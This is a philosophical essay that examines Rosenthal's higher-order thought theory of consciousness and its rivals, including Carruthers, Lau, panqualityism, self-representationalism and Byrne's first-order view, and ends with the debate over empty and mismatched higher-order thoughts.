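In *Explaining Consciousness* (2002), Rosenthal considers two ways in which learning new concepts might make a wine taste richer. The concepts might give the taster's sensory states new qualities, or they might make her aware of differences that were already there. He thinks the first is implausible, because it is unclear how simply acquiring a concept could add qualities to a sensation. He concludes that the concepts must affect how she is aware of her sensations, and on his theory they do this by figuring in her higher-order thoughts.

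Rosenthal then considers the reverse process, in which a listener loses concepts. Someone who knows the sound of an oboe can hear it as an oboe. Without that concept, she might hear it only as a woodwind, and with fewer concepts still, only as a sound. What it is like for her becomes less specific at each stage. Rosenthal concludes that if she lost even the barest higher-order thought about her sensation, having it would no longer be like anything for her.

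Carruthers gives an example that favours the explanation Rosenthal dismisses. When he took up bird-watching on a Scottish estuary, he at first saw only crowds of little grey birds. After he learned to recognise plovers, knots, dunlins and redshanks, they looked so different that he could hardly understand how he had ever confused them. He takes this, along with experiments on learning categories, as evidence that new concepts can change perception itself.

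Rosenthal's own theory of qualities makes this hard to dismiss. If training enables someone to discriminate stimuli that she previously could not tell apart even by guessing, her quality space has gained new places and, by his account, her sensory states have gained new qualities. Experiments are needed to determine whether learning has this effect.

For example, an experimenter could give a beginner three glasses, two with the same wine, and ask her to guess which is the odd one out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she says they all taste the same but picks the right glass in 60 of 90 trials, when chance would give about 30. After a course in wine tasting she scores 60 again, but now says she can taste the difference. Her discrimination has not improved, so the course seems to have changed her awareness, as Rosenthal would expect. If her score had instead risen from 30 to 60, a change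 in her sensory states would be the better explanation.

Even the first result would not show that HOTs were responsible, because a first-order theorist could say that the course had made an existing difference available for reasoning and report. The result would still be a success for Rosenthal, whose theory predicts that what tasting is like can change while the discriminations stay the same.

The last stage of the oboe example is much harder to support. A lens affects how much detail a photograph shows, but a camera without one would still record light. Someone with no HOT about the sound of the oboe might likewise have a completely unspecific experience rather than none. Cases of learning cannot decide between these possibilities, because even a beginner is already aware of tasting something. *Higher-Order Thought and the Problem of Radical Confabulation* lists wine tasting among the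 examples Rosenthal uses to answer doubts that HOTs can be sufficient for experience, and judges his answers inadequate. That judgement seems right about the wine. The example supports the claim that concepts in HOTs influence what an experience is like, but it shows that HOTs are sufficient for experience only if experience is identified with how one's own mind appears to one.

### Rocks and livers

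Alvin Goldman objected in 1993 that if being aware of a mental state makes it conscious, being aware of a rock should make the rock conscious. A defender might reply that mental states have some extra feature that rocks lack. But then that feature may be what makes mental states conscious, in which case the appeal to awareness explains nothing.

Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that a higher-order thought represents the thinker as being in a certain state, and that it is unclear what thinking of oneself as being in a rock state would involve. This answers the objection for rocks but not for livers, since a person can think that she herself is metabolising bilirubin, a pigment that the liver removes from the blood, without the state of her liver becoming conscious. For livers, they suggest that people are not built in a way that lets liver states trigger the spontaneous, seemingly unmediated thoughts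 that the theory requires.

Rosenthal's account of how higher-order awareness develops gives this reply some support. An infant has to work out whether the shape she sees and the shape she feels belong to the same object. Rosenthal suggests that when the answer is unclear, she is briefly puzzled and wonders what one of these inputs represents. To wonder about an input, she must be aware of it, and with repetition such awareness becomes entrenched. She doesn't have to match states of her liver with what she sees or feels, so she would have no occasion to become aware of them.

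Rosenthal therefore predicts that any creature's perceptual states should be conscious to the degree that it must calibrate its senses against one another to perceive successfully. He thinks the calibration is what is useful, and doubts that a state's being conscious adds much. The proposal is speculative, since an infant might match sight and touch by tracking the object, without representing her own states at all. Rosenthal thinks she must represent each input as coming from something independent of her, though not in an adult's terms. A sceptic would question whether this amounts to awareness of her own states.

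A causal explanation shows only why liver states do not normally trigger HOTs. Suppose an implant gave Ana accurate thoughts about her bilirubin that were spontaneous and seemed unmediated. It seems wrong to say that her liver state would then be conscious. Rosenthal can agree, because the transitivity principle applies only to mental states. The implant makes Ana aware of the condition of an organ, but what it is like to be her consists in how her mind appears to her.

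He can also reject the assumption behind Goldman's objection, that awareness transforms its object. A letter counts as read once somebody has read it, although the ink has not changed. Looking closely at a rock does not make it read. In the same way, a mental state can count as conscious because someone is aware of it, without changing in itself. This seems to answer the objection as Goldman put it. But while everyone agrees that a letter needs only a reader to count as read, critics do not agree that mental red needs only suitable awareness to be felt.

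### How an unconscious thought can be enough

A common objection is that a thought cannot make another state conscious if it is not conscious itself. Rosenthal replies that this wrongly assumes the higher-order thought passes its own consciousness on to the state. On his view, the higher-order thought need only make the person aware of being in the state.

He cites subliminal perception to show that an unconscious state can make someone aware of something. In subliminal perception, a person is aware of a masked colour without being aware that she is aware of it. Weisberg and Rosenthal add that she can be conscious of a thing without perceiving it, because thinking of it as present is enough. A higher-order thought can therefore make her conscious of her own state without her perceiving that state through an inner sense.

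Subliminal perception is good evidence that awareness can itself be unconscious. But there is nothing it is like to see a masked colour, so critics may ask why unconscious awareness of a mental state should bring experience when unconscious awareness of a colour does not. Rosenthal can reply that the two differ in content. A subliminal perception represents the colour of a patch, while a HOT represents the person as seeing it, so something about her own mind appears to her only in the second case. Whether that difference is enough depends on the first step of his reasoning, which subliminal perception cannot support.

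### Carruthers and the second content of a percept

Carruthers also explains felt character by higher-order representation, but he locates that character in the percept itself. He proposes that perceptual information goes to at least two short-term stores. One guides the details of movement, and its contents are not conscious. The other makes percepts available to the systems that form beliefs and plans. In people, these systems include a mind-reading system, which attributes mental states to oneself and others. A percept in the second store is conscious because the mind-reading system could form a higher-order thought about it, even if it never does.

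It may seem strange that a thought that never occurs could make a percept feel like something. Carruthers uses the example of a weather forecast to explain how the possible uses of a state can affect what it represents. Someone who hears the forecast may believe that it will be windy and cold without ever separately concluding that it will be windy. Her belief still has both parts, because she is disposed to draw that conclusion if she needs it.

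Carruthers finds a similar effect in perception. People who put on lenses that invert the visual field at first see everything upside down. If they can move around and act, they eventually see things the right way up. The light reaching their eyes is the same as when they first put the lenses on, but the systems that control action have learned to use the visual information differently. He concludes that the percepts now represent something different, even when the person is sitting quietly and thinking about something else.

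In the same way, Carruthers thinks, availability to a mind-reading system gives a percept of red the further content of *seeming* red. This second content is as detailed as the first. Someone watching leaves move in the wind sees subtler changes than she has concepts to describe, and he thinks her percept also represents the seeming of those changes in equal detail.

This is meant to explain how experience can be so rich without an enormous number of HOTs. On Rosenthal's theory, people need actual HOTs about whatever they consciously experience at any moment. Carruthers thinks that representing all this detail a second time in thought would overload the mind. Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that there is so much detail to represent. A person can be aware of a dense grove at the edge of her vision without making out the shapes and colours of the trees, and people are often surprised to learn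 how little they see there.

They also doubt that a disposition can play the role Carruthers gives it. Being disposed to see something is not the same as seeing it. And a person may be disposed to notice the feeling in her left foot as soon as someone mentions it, even if the feeling was not conscious before. Carruthers can answer the first point, since he thinks the disposition gives the percept a content before any HOT occurs. The foot example is harder for him, because he would have to say either that the feeling was conscious all along or that it was not in the right store until someone mentioned it.

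His explanation also needs to limit which uses of a percept affect its content. A greengrocer's percept of a tomato is available to whatever part of his mind sets prices, but it does not represent the tomato as costing fifty pence. Carruthers suggests that a state's immediate inferential connections matter most. Once people understand the difference between how things are and how they seem, they can judge that something seems red on the same grounds on which they judge that it is red. This distinguishes judgments about how things seem from judgments about price well enough, but it makes the nature of experience depend on how the relevant inferences work.

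Young children pose a further problem for Carruthers. His account requires a mind-reading system that includes an understanding of the difference between appearance and reality. He reports that children are usually thought to gain this understanding between three and four, although some researchers put it at two or earlier. His account therefore seems to imply that there is nothing it is like for a baby to see a red ball. Rosenthal's account of the puzzled infant demands less, if he is right to treat her puzzlement as a form of higher-order awareness.

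Carruthers considers whether his explanation is empty, like the claim that opium puts people to sleep because it is a soporific. The second content of a percept is supposed to explain why someone thinks, "What an interesting experience!" Yet the percept has that content partly because it tends to cause such thoughts. He replies that the content involves more than this tendency, since the percept also represents red in fine detail and normally results from red things. He concedes that his account cannot explain why people make higher-order judgements at all.

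Carruthers also explains why it still seems possible for a state to represent both red and seeming red without feeling like anything. A person can learn to sort chicks into two groups by touch without knowing that one group is male and the other female. She might imagine a chick physically identical to one in the first group but belonging to the second, but this would not show that the groups differ non-physically. Carruthers thinks people recognise the feel of red by a similar kind of concept, one that contains nothing about what the state does. So they can imagine a state that has all the same functions but lacks the feel, whatever the feel turns out to be.

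Weisberg and Rosenthal explain the same intuition by saying that people are usually unaware of their HOTs, so consciousness seems to belong to the sensation itself. The HOT may also leave out or compress the features someone could use to describe the quality, so the quality seems simple and indescribable. If either explanation is right, the sense that something is missing is weak evidence that anything is missing. But neither explanation gives a positive reason to believe that awareness is all there is to experience.

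### Lau and similarity

Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who has worked with Rosenthal, gives the higher-order level a smaller role. In *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022), Lau argues that a monitoring system determines whether activity in the brain's sensory areas is a real perception of the world or just noise. As Weisberg and Rosenthal describe his theory, the system marks some sensory states as real perceptions, which lets other parts of the mind use them in ways that they cannot use unconscious ones. The system works more like a pointer to the sensory state than a full representation of it.

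A marker of this kind might explain why something seems to be there, but not why it looks orange rather than yellow. Lau appeals to similarity to explain the colour. In *The Mnemonic Basis of Subjective Experience* (2022), he and Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming argue that how an experience feels depends on an implicit memory of how the percept relates to others. In Ana's case, the system that marks her percept of sample 5 as real also has access to how it relates to the rest of the row. She implicitly knows that the colour is more like sample 2's than sample 9's, without having to think about either.

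Lau tries to explain where the comparative content comes from. Rosenthal holds that a HOT represents a quality by its place relative to other qualities, but he says little about how a thought gets such detailed content. If Lau is right, the higher-order system does not have to reproduce these relations in a thought, because it can draw on how the brain already encodes the percepts. This would also help explain why experiences seem comparative when people describe them but immediate when people have them.

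The marker is also supposed to explain why a colour that someone sees seems really present while one that she imagines does not. Rosenthal can say that one higher-order thought represents her as seeing and the other represents her as imagining. This difference in content does not obviously explain her sense that the colour is in front of her, which is close to what Levine thought higher-order theories leave out. Lau's account at least identifies a process that could produce that sense, because the monitoring system treats the percept she has when seeing, but not the one she has when imagining, as a sign of how the world is now.

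Weisberg and Rosenthal are unsure whether the marker makes anyone aware of being in a state. Lau does not endorse the transitivity principle, so this need not trouble him. The two suggest that he may have described how the brain implements a higher-order theory, although they do not see what evidence would settle whether he has. If he has, his account and Rosenthal's could both be true.

Having the marker and the similarity information does not obviously involve feeling anything. A paint manufacturer's catalogue can record how close every shade is to every other, and a smoke alarm can separate smoke from steam, but few people would think a device that did both had experiences. Lau can say that this information guides belief and action in a person in ways that it does not in the device. But to answer the charge, he would still have to identify an experience's being like something with having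 this kind of access to the information, which is the same kind of identification Rosenthal makes.

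## Rival accounts of how qualities and awareness fit together

Rosenthal, Carruthers and Lau all try to explain experience by what mental states represent and do. Anyone who doubts that this could account for the redness of red can instead adopt panqualityism, which treats redness as a basic property of matter that exists whether or not anybody experiences it. A functional theory then has to explain only how people become aware of redness. The view's main defender, the philosopher Sam Coleman, proposes in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* (2016) that the world ultimately consists of "unexperienced qualia", which are just like the qualities people find in experience except that nobody has to be experiencing them.

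### Qualities as basic properties of matter

Physicists describe negative charge by what it does. Negatively charged things repel one another and attract positively charged ones, but this leaves open what charge is in itself. Following a suggestion of Bertrand Russell's, Russellian monists hold that basic physical things also have intrinsic properties, which help make up human consciousness. Panpsychists think these properties are experiences. Coleman objects that even if many tiny subjects of experience come together, it doesn't seem to follow that a larger one exists. If the intrinsic properties are instead unfelt qualities, this problem doesn't arise, because such qualities can exist without subjects.

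Coleman's panqualityism treats qualities as more than the roles they play. Suppose Ana's visual state has the quality q5 while she is looking at sample 5, but she is unaware of it. For Rosenthal, q5 is then only a property that lets her tell sample 5 from its neighbours. For Coleman, her brain already contains an actual orange quality, and she lacks only awareness of it. He thinks a higher-order thought (HOT) supplies that awareness, and compares HOTs to spotlights that pick out minute areas of a universe full of qualities. Panqualityism would answer the charge if it were only a complaint about reducing qualities to roles.

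### A thought that contains its quality

A spotlight has to reach the thing it lights, and Coleman doubts that Rosenthal's HOTs do. In *Quotational higher-order thought theory* (2015), Coleman imagines a sheet of blue velvet with a figure of a rabbit pressed up into it from below. A viewer can make out the ears and learn a good deal about the figure, but all she sees is velvet. In the same way, he argues, a HOT that describes a sensory state puts only its own description into the person's stream of consciousness. (Cases in which the description is wrong, or describes nothing, make the complaint more vivid.)

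He therefore wants a HOT that presents the sensory state itself, and he models it on quotation. Mihálik (2020), in *Panqualityism, Awareness and the Explanatory Gap*, illustrates this with the sentence "Jim wrote 'cat' in his notebook", which refers to a word, not an animal, by containing that word. A quotational HOT likewise consists of a mental frame with a sensory state inside, so Ana's thought would contain q5 rather than describe its place among the nine samples. The comparison is not exact, because "cat" in the sentence stands for a word that people can write many times, whereas the q5 in Ana's thought stands only for itself.

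Coleman explains the frame functionally, so any sufficiently complex physical system could in principle have one. He also hopes to capture the sense that experienced qualities are "right there", not merely things people have information about. But a frame in a gallery displays a painting because visitors look at it. Nobody inside Ana's brain looks at the framed quality, so the framing itself has to make her aware of it.

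### The gap at awareness

Chalmers argues that panqualityism fails by a standard its defenders usually accept. In his best-known argument against materialism, he asks readers to conceive of a zombie, a physical replica of a person that has no experience. If such a replica is conceivable, he argues, it is possible, and so the physical facts are not enough for experience. Panqualityists tend to agree, which is one reason they add qualities to the physical facts. Chalmers then asks them to conceive of a replica of Ana that has all her qualities and HOTs but is not aware of any of the qualities. If this replica is also conceivable, then by the same reasoning panqualityism leaves out something needed for awareness.

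Chalmers supports the argument by claiming that awareness has a feel of its own, in addition to that of the qualities it reveals, and that no merely functional state can constitute a feel. Coleman denies that awareness feels like anything. When he attends to his awareness of red, he finds only the red. He thinks this is unsurprising, since a television camera does not appear in its own shots. People who report a feel of awareness may be noticing something else, such as mental effort or the conscious thought "I am aware".

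He also argues that if the feel of being aware of red made no reference to red, nobody could recognise it as the feel of being aware of *red*. If it did include red, then red would appear twice in experience, and he is certain that it doesn't. The argument assumes that the feel would be an extra item alongside the colour. A defender of Chalmers could reply that the feel is just the way the colour is present, so red appears only once. But Mihálik thinks Coleman has at least made Chalmers's claim too controversial to support a decisive objection.

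Coleman also says that nobody can really conceive of the replica. He thinks that conceiving of a zombie requires subtracting some sensory quality from the world, and the replica has every quality that Ana has. But his own theory allows awareness to be subtracted instead, because it distinguishes an orange quality that exists unfelt in Ana's brain from the same quality when she is aware of it. Someone who tries to conceive of the replica can leave all the qualities in its brain and suppose that none of them is present to it.

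### Mihálik and intimate access

Mihálik, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues for an explanatory gap at awareness without assuming that awareness has a feel. He relies on how closely people seem to know the qualities they experience. Someone can be aware that John has a younger sister without having met her or seen a photograph. Mihálik calls this weak awareness. The redness of a ripe tomato seems much more intimately present to the person who sees it, and he calls this strong awareness. He argues that awareness of qualities is strong and that quotation can explain at most weak awareness, so quotational panqualityism does not explain our awareness of qualities.

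The second premise adapts an objection that Levine raised against the philosopher Katalin Balog. She holds that when people think about their experiences in a distinctively first-person way, the experience is part of what physically makes up the thought. Levine asks how the experience's physical presence in the thought makes it present *to the thinker*. Usually, what a thought is made of doesn't affect what the thinker is aware of. For example, a person's thoughts involve a great many neurons, but people didn't know about neurons until scientists discovered them.

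Coleman, unlike Balog, makes the quality part of the thought itself, not just part of whatever physically realises the thought. Mihálik replies that this still leaves the connection unexplained. He grants that the thought is about the quality because it contains it, without a description coming between them. But he argues that awareness can be direct in this sense without the quality seeming intimately present to anyone. He concludes that one can conceive of replicas who have our qualities and quotational HOTs but lack strong awareness.

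A panqualityist might settle for weak awareness. Mihálik thinks this would undermine the reason for believing in basic qualities, which is that people seem to know so well what redness is. If they did not know it intimately, they could hardly be sure that it resists reduction, and Rosenthal might be right that the qualities in experience are physical. Rosenthal is not committed to basic qualities, and Mihálik doubts that materialist defenders of higher-order theories need to accept strong awareness at all, so Mihálik's argument does not automatically apply to them. It would apply only on a view like Levine's, that the blue of the sky is present to a person in a way that representing it cannot explain.

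Coleman does not try to build qualities out of discriminations, yet critics ask him almost the same question they ask Rosenthal, namely why this functional arrangement should make a quality felt. The question therefore does not depend on a role-based account of qualities, and replacing that account with thick qualities does not remove it.

Coleman and Chalmers disagree about how serious the question is because they disagree about where the hard problem lies. Coleman thinks zombie arguments get most of their force from qualities, which resist functional explanation, and that awareness on its own is suited to a functional theory. In a passage Mihálik quotes, Chalmers says the hardest part is explaining how we experience qualities, rather than explaining the qualities themselves. If Coleman is right, Rosenthal's weak point is his theory of qualities, and his theory of awareness could be correct.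 But it hardly matters which theory of qualities Rosenthal adopts if Chalmers is right.

### Qualities in the world instead of the brain

Rosenberg (2023), in *First-Order Representationalist Panqualityism*, identifies a further problem with Coleman's theory. If a thought presents a quality by containing it, then part of Ana's brain must literally be orange when she sees something orange, but brains look pink and grey. Coleman can answer that what an observer sees when looking at a brain depends on the qualities in the observer's own head. Rosenberg accepts that this answer is coherent but thinks it departs too far from our ordinary view of where colours are.

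Rosenberg prefers to treat red as a quality of the tomato. It is still a basic quality that can exist unfelt, but a person becomes aware of it by having a perceptual state that represents it in the right way, without needing a higher-order thought. To show why this leaves a smaller gap than quotation does, he compares a reel of film labelled as being screened with a projector showing the film. The label would explain little about how anyone comes to see the colours, and the projector much more.

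The comparison makes projection look better partly because it suggests an audience in front of the screen, but the brain has no audience in either case. Rosenberg concedes that some people will find the gap between representing a quality and being conscious of it just as wide, and he doubts that arguments could settle the matter.

Hallucinations raise another problem for his view. A person can hallucinate purple when nothing purple is present, so Rosenberg says that representing purple is enough to give her experience a purple character. He adds that on some accounts of representation, people could not represent a quality that had never existed. But during the hallucination, the representation makes the experience feel as it does without a purple object. The quality on the tomato then explains less about why anything feels like something than panqualityists had hoped.

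### Awareness as part of the experience

Coleman's framed quality is one way to make awareness less separate from its object. *Consciousness and Mental Quotation* takes a similar view without making basic qualities central, and identifies the conscious state with the whole formed by the quotation and the state inside it. Other philosophers think that awareness is part of a conscious experience from the start. On this view, an experience is never complete but unfelt until a second state makes it felt, so the charge seems not to apply.

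Uriah Kriegel defends the best-known version, self-representationalism. He holds that even a uniform experience of blue includes both an awareness of blue and an inner awareness of that awareness. The inner awareness usually stays at the edge of attention, but the experience could not be felt without it. The simplest way to develop this view would be to say that a percept of the sky also represents itself. According to Coleman, Kriegel avoids this because the most promising naturalistic accounts of representation hold, roughly, that a representation is caused by what it represents, and no state can cause itself.

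Kriegel therefore divides the conscious state into two parts. The first is sensory and represents the sky. The second represents the first, and by doing so indirectly represents the whole state. This avoids self-causation but brings back a version of the charge. The sensory part may be able to occur without the second, as when someone perceives a colour unconsciously. If so, critics can ask why adding a part that represents the sensory part should make the state felt. Calling the two parts one state does not answer that question.

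Mihálik similarly argues that Kriegel's inner awareness works by representation, so it gives only indirect access, which cannot amount to strong awareness. Kriegel and Coleman also disagree about whether this inner awareness exists. Kriegel says people constantly feel it but cannot find it by introspection. Coleman cannot find it either, and he asks how Kriegel could know what it feels like if introspection does not reveal it. Kriegel could answer that people can feel something without being able to attend to it, but this makes the feeling poor evidence for his theory.

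Someone persuaded by these objections could drop representation and say that people are simply acquainted with their experiences or with the qualities in them. Anna Giustina has argued that acquaintance should be taken seriously as an alternative to self-representation. Levine treats acquaintance as a basic relation between people and what they experience, and he identifies it with consciousness. On his view, being acquainted with a quality is the same thing as experiencing it, so there is no further question of why acquaintance comes with a feel.

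On Levine's view, the relation of acquaintance itself needs a place in the physical world, but nobody has explained why some physical systems are acquainted with anything, or how a brain comes to be. Rosenthal also ends with an identification, between what an experience is like and how one's mind appears to one, but he offers an account of how a brain could produce the appearance.

Mihálik considers two ways of fitting such a relation into panqualityism. The first is to suppose that basic qualities already involve a primitive form of awareness, and that the right organisation turns many instances of it into the awareness of a person. Its defenders would have to explain which organisation does this, and why. The second is to accept as a brute fact that awareness emerges in complex brains. This makes it hard to see how awareness could affect behaviour, if every physical effect already has a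 purely physical cause. That is a serious problem, because people's awareness of blue does seem to be what leads them to say that the sky looks blue.

### Byrne's case against mental qualities

Coleman treats qualities as mental and basic. Byrne, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the mind has no qualities of the kind Rosenthal describes. He begins with Rosenthal's claim that people can introspect mental red. If people can notice it so easily, one would expect them to have a word for it. Rosenthal thinks they do, because he holds that "red" means one thing when people apply it to a tomato and another when they apply it to an experience.

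Rosenthal's first argument that "red" has a double meaning concerns the phrase "red experience". He reasons that because this phrase means the same as "experience of a red physical object", "red" in it must mean "of a red physical object", which is not what it means in "red tomato". Byrne answers that the phrase is an idiom. Nobody looks for a special meaning of "red" to explain "red tape", and people likewise have to learn "red experience" as a whole, mostly from philosophers.

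The second argument concerns afterimages, such as the coloured patch that someone sees on a white wall after staring at a bright square. Rosenthal argues that an afterimage cannot be red in the way a tomato is, because it reflects no light. He takes the word "red" to describe the experience when people call an afterimage red. Byrne thinks that people are talking about the patch that seems to be on the wall, which may not exist. If, as J. J. C. Smart held, there are no afterimages, only experiences of seeming to see them, then "This afterimage is red" is not strictly true and does not support a second meaning of "red".

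Rosenthal replies that people know they are not seeing a physical object, and so use the word for their experience. Byrne points out that they have other ways to describe it. A person who knows she is hallucinating can say, for example, that she is having hallucinations of faces. He also notes that people can sensibly say an afterimage is the same shade of red as a tomato. If "red" had two meanings, this should sound as odd as saying that you and a low-carb diet are both healthy.

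Byrne concludes that "red" does not have the second meaning, and that it would if there were mental qualities of Rosenthal's kind. Someone could object that mental qualities exist but are too hard to notice for people to have named them. Byrne thinks Rosenthal can't make this objection, because Rosenthal's theory requires a person to have a thought about mental red whenever she consciously sees something red. If the quality were that hard to notice, conscious seeing would be much rarer than it is.

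He then keeps three of Rosenthal's claims that he regards as insights: a state is conscious because the person in it is conscious *of* something, what she is conscious of includes qualities, and those qualities can exist when nobody is conscious of them. If there is no mental red, the obvious candidate for the quality is the red of the tomato, which stays red in a closed refrigerator. The result is a first-order theory close to one that Dretske held. An experience is conscious because it makes the person aware of the world, and she need not also be aware of the experience.

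The theory has an attractive answer to the charge. It posits no unfelt mental red, so nobody has to explain how such a thing becomes felt. Byrne also doubts that anything is missing once a person is conscious of the tomato's colour. He thinks it seems possible for a second person to be conscious of exactly the same things in exactly the same way, without her state being conscious, only if one pictures consciousness as a light inside the mind. In his view, people would presumably notice such a light if it existed, as they notice a desk lamp.

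### What Rosenthal can reply

Rosenthal's best reply is to reject the link between mental qualities and the word "red". He bases his case for mental qualities on discrimination rather than vocabulary, and insists that we have reliable third-person knowledge of them. Byrne has to accept that seeing red and seeing green put a person in different states, whatever she calls them, but he can still deny that she is aware of the properties that distinguish those states.

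This narrows the dispute to whether people are aware of their own perceptual states or only of the world through them. Rosenthal's HOTs must somehow represent mental red, but they don't obviously need a second sense of "red" to do it. Ana can think that sample 5 looks a little yellower to her than sample 4, using "yellower" in its ordinary sense for the colours of things and "looks to her" to say something about her own state. Byrne will take this as a thought about how the samples appear, and it doesn't by itself show that she is aware of a mental quality. But his argument from language doesn't rule out that she is.

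Rosenthal can also object that Byrne's theory makes all perception conscious, since to perceive a thing is to be conscious of it. Byrne accepts this consequence and questions the evidence for unconscious perception, though he claims only that the issue is unsettled. A masked colour might speed up later processing without being perceived. Patients with blindsight, who deny seeing things in part of the visual field but guess well about them, might have very poor conscious vision and be cautious about reporting it. Byrne's theory is still more vulnerable to experimental evidence than Rosenthal's, because a single clear case of unconscious perception would refute its simple form.

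If red can be perceived unconsciously, Byrne would have to say what distinguishes conscious perception of red from unconscious perception of the same red. Rosenthal would then ask why that factor should make the perception felt, which is the same question critics ask him. If red can't be perceived unconsciously, a difficulty about colour remains. Rosenberg cites another paper in which Byrne argues that the familiar anti-physicalist arguments reappear as arguments about the colours of objects. Someone who doubts that the redness in her experience could be a physical property of her brain may find it just as hard to believe that a tomato's redness is a physical property of its skin.

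## When higher-order awareness misdescribes its target or has none

First-order theorists such as Byrne agree with Rosenthal that Ana has an experience of red when she looks at a ripe tomato in ordinary conditions. Her visual state is the kind that red things produce, and her HOT represents her as seeing red. The theories differ when the HOT is wrong. Rosenthal explains awareness of one's own states as a kind of representation, and people can represent things inaccurately or represent things that do not exist, as a child does when she thinks about Santa Claus. So it seems possible for Ana to think that she is seeing green when her visual state has mental red, or when she is in no visual state at all, in which case her HOT is empty.

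### Four cases

Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought (HOT) determines what an experience is like. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that if Ana has a suitable thought that she is seeing red, what it is like for her is the same whether she is seeing red, green or nothing.

Jonah Wilberg defended a different higher-order theory in 2010, which requires the HOT to have a real target. According to Berger's *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*, Wilberg holds that a state is conscious only in the respects that the HOT represents roughly accurately. A first-order theorist thinks the visual state is conscious without any HOT if it meets her other conditions, such as being available for reasoning and report. The table assumes that Ana's mental red meets these conditions.

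| Ana's visual state | Her HOT | Rosenthal | Wilberg | First-order theorist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental red | That she is seeing red | Like seeing red | Like seeing red | Like seeing red |
| Mental red | That she is seeing green | Like seeing green | She consciously sees the tomato, but not its colour | Like seeing red |
| No visual quality | That she is seeing green | Like seeing green | No visual experience | No visual experience |
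| Mental red | None | No visual experience | No visual experience | Like seeing red |

Wilberg's verdict on the mismatched HOT is hard to picture, because it means that Ana consciously sees a tomato that looks neither red nor green to her, and presumably not grey either.

Rosenthal treats mismatched and empty HOTs alike, and has called the distinction between them "in an important way arbitrary". Ana is always in some mental state, so one can describe an empty HOT as a very inaccurate thought about a state she is in. One can also describe a mismatched HOT as a thought about a state that does not exist. Wilberg needs the distinction because, on his view, it determines whether Ana has a visual experience at all. He could perhaps draw it by asking which state, if any, caused her HOT.

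### Which state has work to do

Critics used cases like these against higher-order theories well before Wilberg wrote. Lau and Brown, in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?*, trace the argument to Karen Neander in 1998, Katalin Balog in 2000 and Levine in 2001. According to this argument, the theory appears to need both a visual state and a HOT, but one of them seems irrelevant when the two conflict. Ana, for example, has mental red and a HOT of green when she sees the tomato. If her experience is like seeing red, it follows the visual state and the HOT seems irrelevant. If it is like seeing green, it follows the HOT and the visual state seems irrelevant.

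The first alternative is less damaging than it looks, because the HOT could determine whether Ana has an experience while the visual state determines which colour she experiences. But then it would not matter how the HOT represented the visual state, as long as it was about that state. Rosenthal cannot accept this, since he thinks an experience is like something for Ana because of how her mind appears to her, and a thought that she is seeing green does not make it appear to her that she is seeing red.

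He therefore accepts the second alternative but denies that it leaves the visual state idle. On his view, the HOT governs felt character, but mental qualities still govern perceptual processing, even when people are unaware of them. If Ana had to guess which of two objects matched a red sample, her mental red might still lead her to choose the tomato, although it looked green to her. Raffman's participants did something similar on a smaller scale when they adjusted the disk.

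This answers the complaint that the quality does nothing. But Neander and Levine were asking what the quality contributes to experience, and Rosenthal agrees that the HOT determines what the experience is like. Weisberg and Rosenthal acknowledge the resulting worry that a two-state theory has become a one-state theory with no obvious advantage over a first-order theory. They also ask how a thought with no sensory quality could account for the richness of experience when the sensation is missing. Comparative concepts help to explain how Ana's thought could specify a particular green, but not why specifying it should amount to experiencing green.

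A defender might try to rule out the troublesome cases instead. Weisberg and Rosenthal consider a suggestion they associate with Rocco Gennaro, that a HOT might need feedback from the visual state to form. A missing or badly mismatched state would then prevent the HOT, so Ana might take green for turquoise but not for red. According to *A heterodox defense of the actualist higher-order thought theory*, Rosenthal has also pointed out that anyone with independent reasons to think such errors never happen could add a provision to the theory that excludes them.

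Weisberg and Rosenthal concede that this may miss the point. The critic wants to know which state explains what the experience is like even when the two match, and imagining a mismatch is a way to find out. Similarly, an engineer can work out which of two cables is holding up a lamp by considering what would happen if one snapped, even if neither ever will.

### The 2011 exchange in *Analysis*

In 2011 Block used the empty case to argue that ambitious higher-order theories are incoherent. These theories, unlike modest ones, are meant to explain phenomenal consciousness, his name for the kind of consciousness that Nagel described. The journal *Analysis* published his paper, "The Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness Is Defunct", with replies from Rosenthal and Weisberg.

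Suppose Ana has an empty HOT that she is seeing green. On an ambitious theory, she is just as conscious as someone who has the same HOT and is in the visual state it describes. Block asks which of her states is the conscious one. By the transitivity principle, it should be the state she is aware of being in, but that state does not exist, so it cannot be conscious. The HOT exists, but she is not aware of having it, so the principle implies that it is not conscious either. A modest theorist avoids the problem by saying that Ana merely thinks she is seeing green and that there need be nothing it is like for her.

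Farrell (2017), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, sets out the argument as a derivation of a contradiction. Here it is applied to Ana, with "seeing green" meaning being in a visual state with mental green:

1. Seeing green is a conscious state of Ana's, but she is not seeing green.
2. If seeing green is a conscious state of hers, there is something it is like for her to see green.
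3. If there is something it is like for her to see green, the felt character of seeing green is occurring.
4. If that felt character is occurring, she is seeing green.
5. So Ana is seeing green and is not seeing green.

The first step describes an empty higher-order thought as an ambitious theorist would, and the second follows from Nagel's definition. Rosenthal and Weisberg have to reject the fourth step. Block says that rejecting it "amounts to abusing the notion of what-it-is-like-ness".

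Rosenthal replied that someone can be in a conscious state without being in the state she is aware of being in. "Is in a conscious state" would then work like "is looking for a unicorn", which can be true of someone even though there are no unicorns. Berger and Brown, in *Rosenthal's Representationalism*, add that Rosenthal tends to avoid the term "phenomenal consciousness" because he thinks using it assumes from the outset that consciousness and mental qualities are inseparable.

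Weisberg (2011) readily admitted to abusing Block's notion of phenomenal consciousness. He distinguished a moderate reading of the term, on which it just means experience, from a zealous reading, on which it means something distinct from any cognitive, intentional or functional property. Block's original account of the term lends itself to the zealous reading. Weisberg argued that the higher-order theory is incoherent only on the zealous reading, and that no theorist should accept that reading.

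Farrell thinks such replies fail to engage with Block's argument. They give "the felt character of seeing green" a looser meaning, on which it occurs as long as Ana represents herself as seeing green. Farrell thinks ordinary usage favours Block. Someone who does not have a migraine now can explain why she avoids them by saying that there is something it is like to have one. She seems to mean that a migraine feels a certain way whenever she has one. This fits naturally with the idea that the feel belongs to the migraine itself, not to a separate thought about it.

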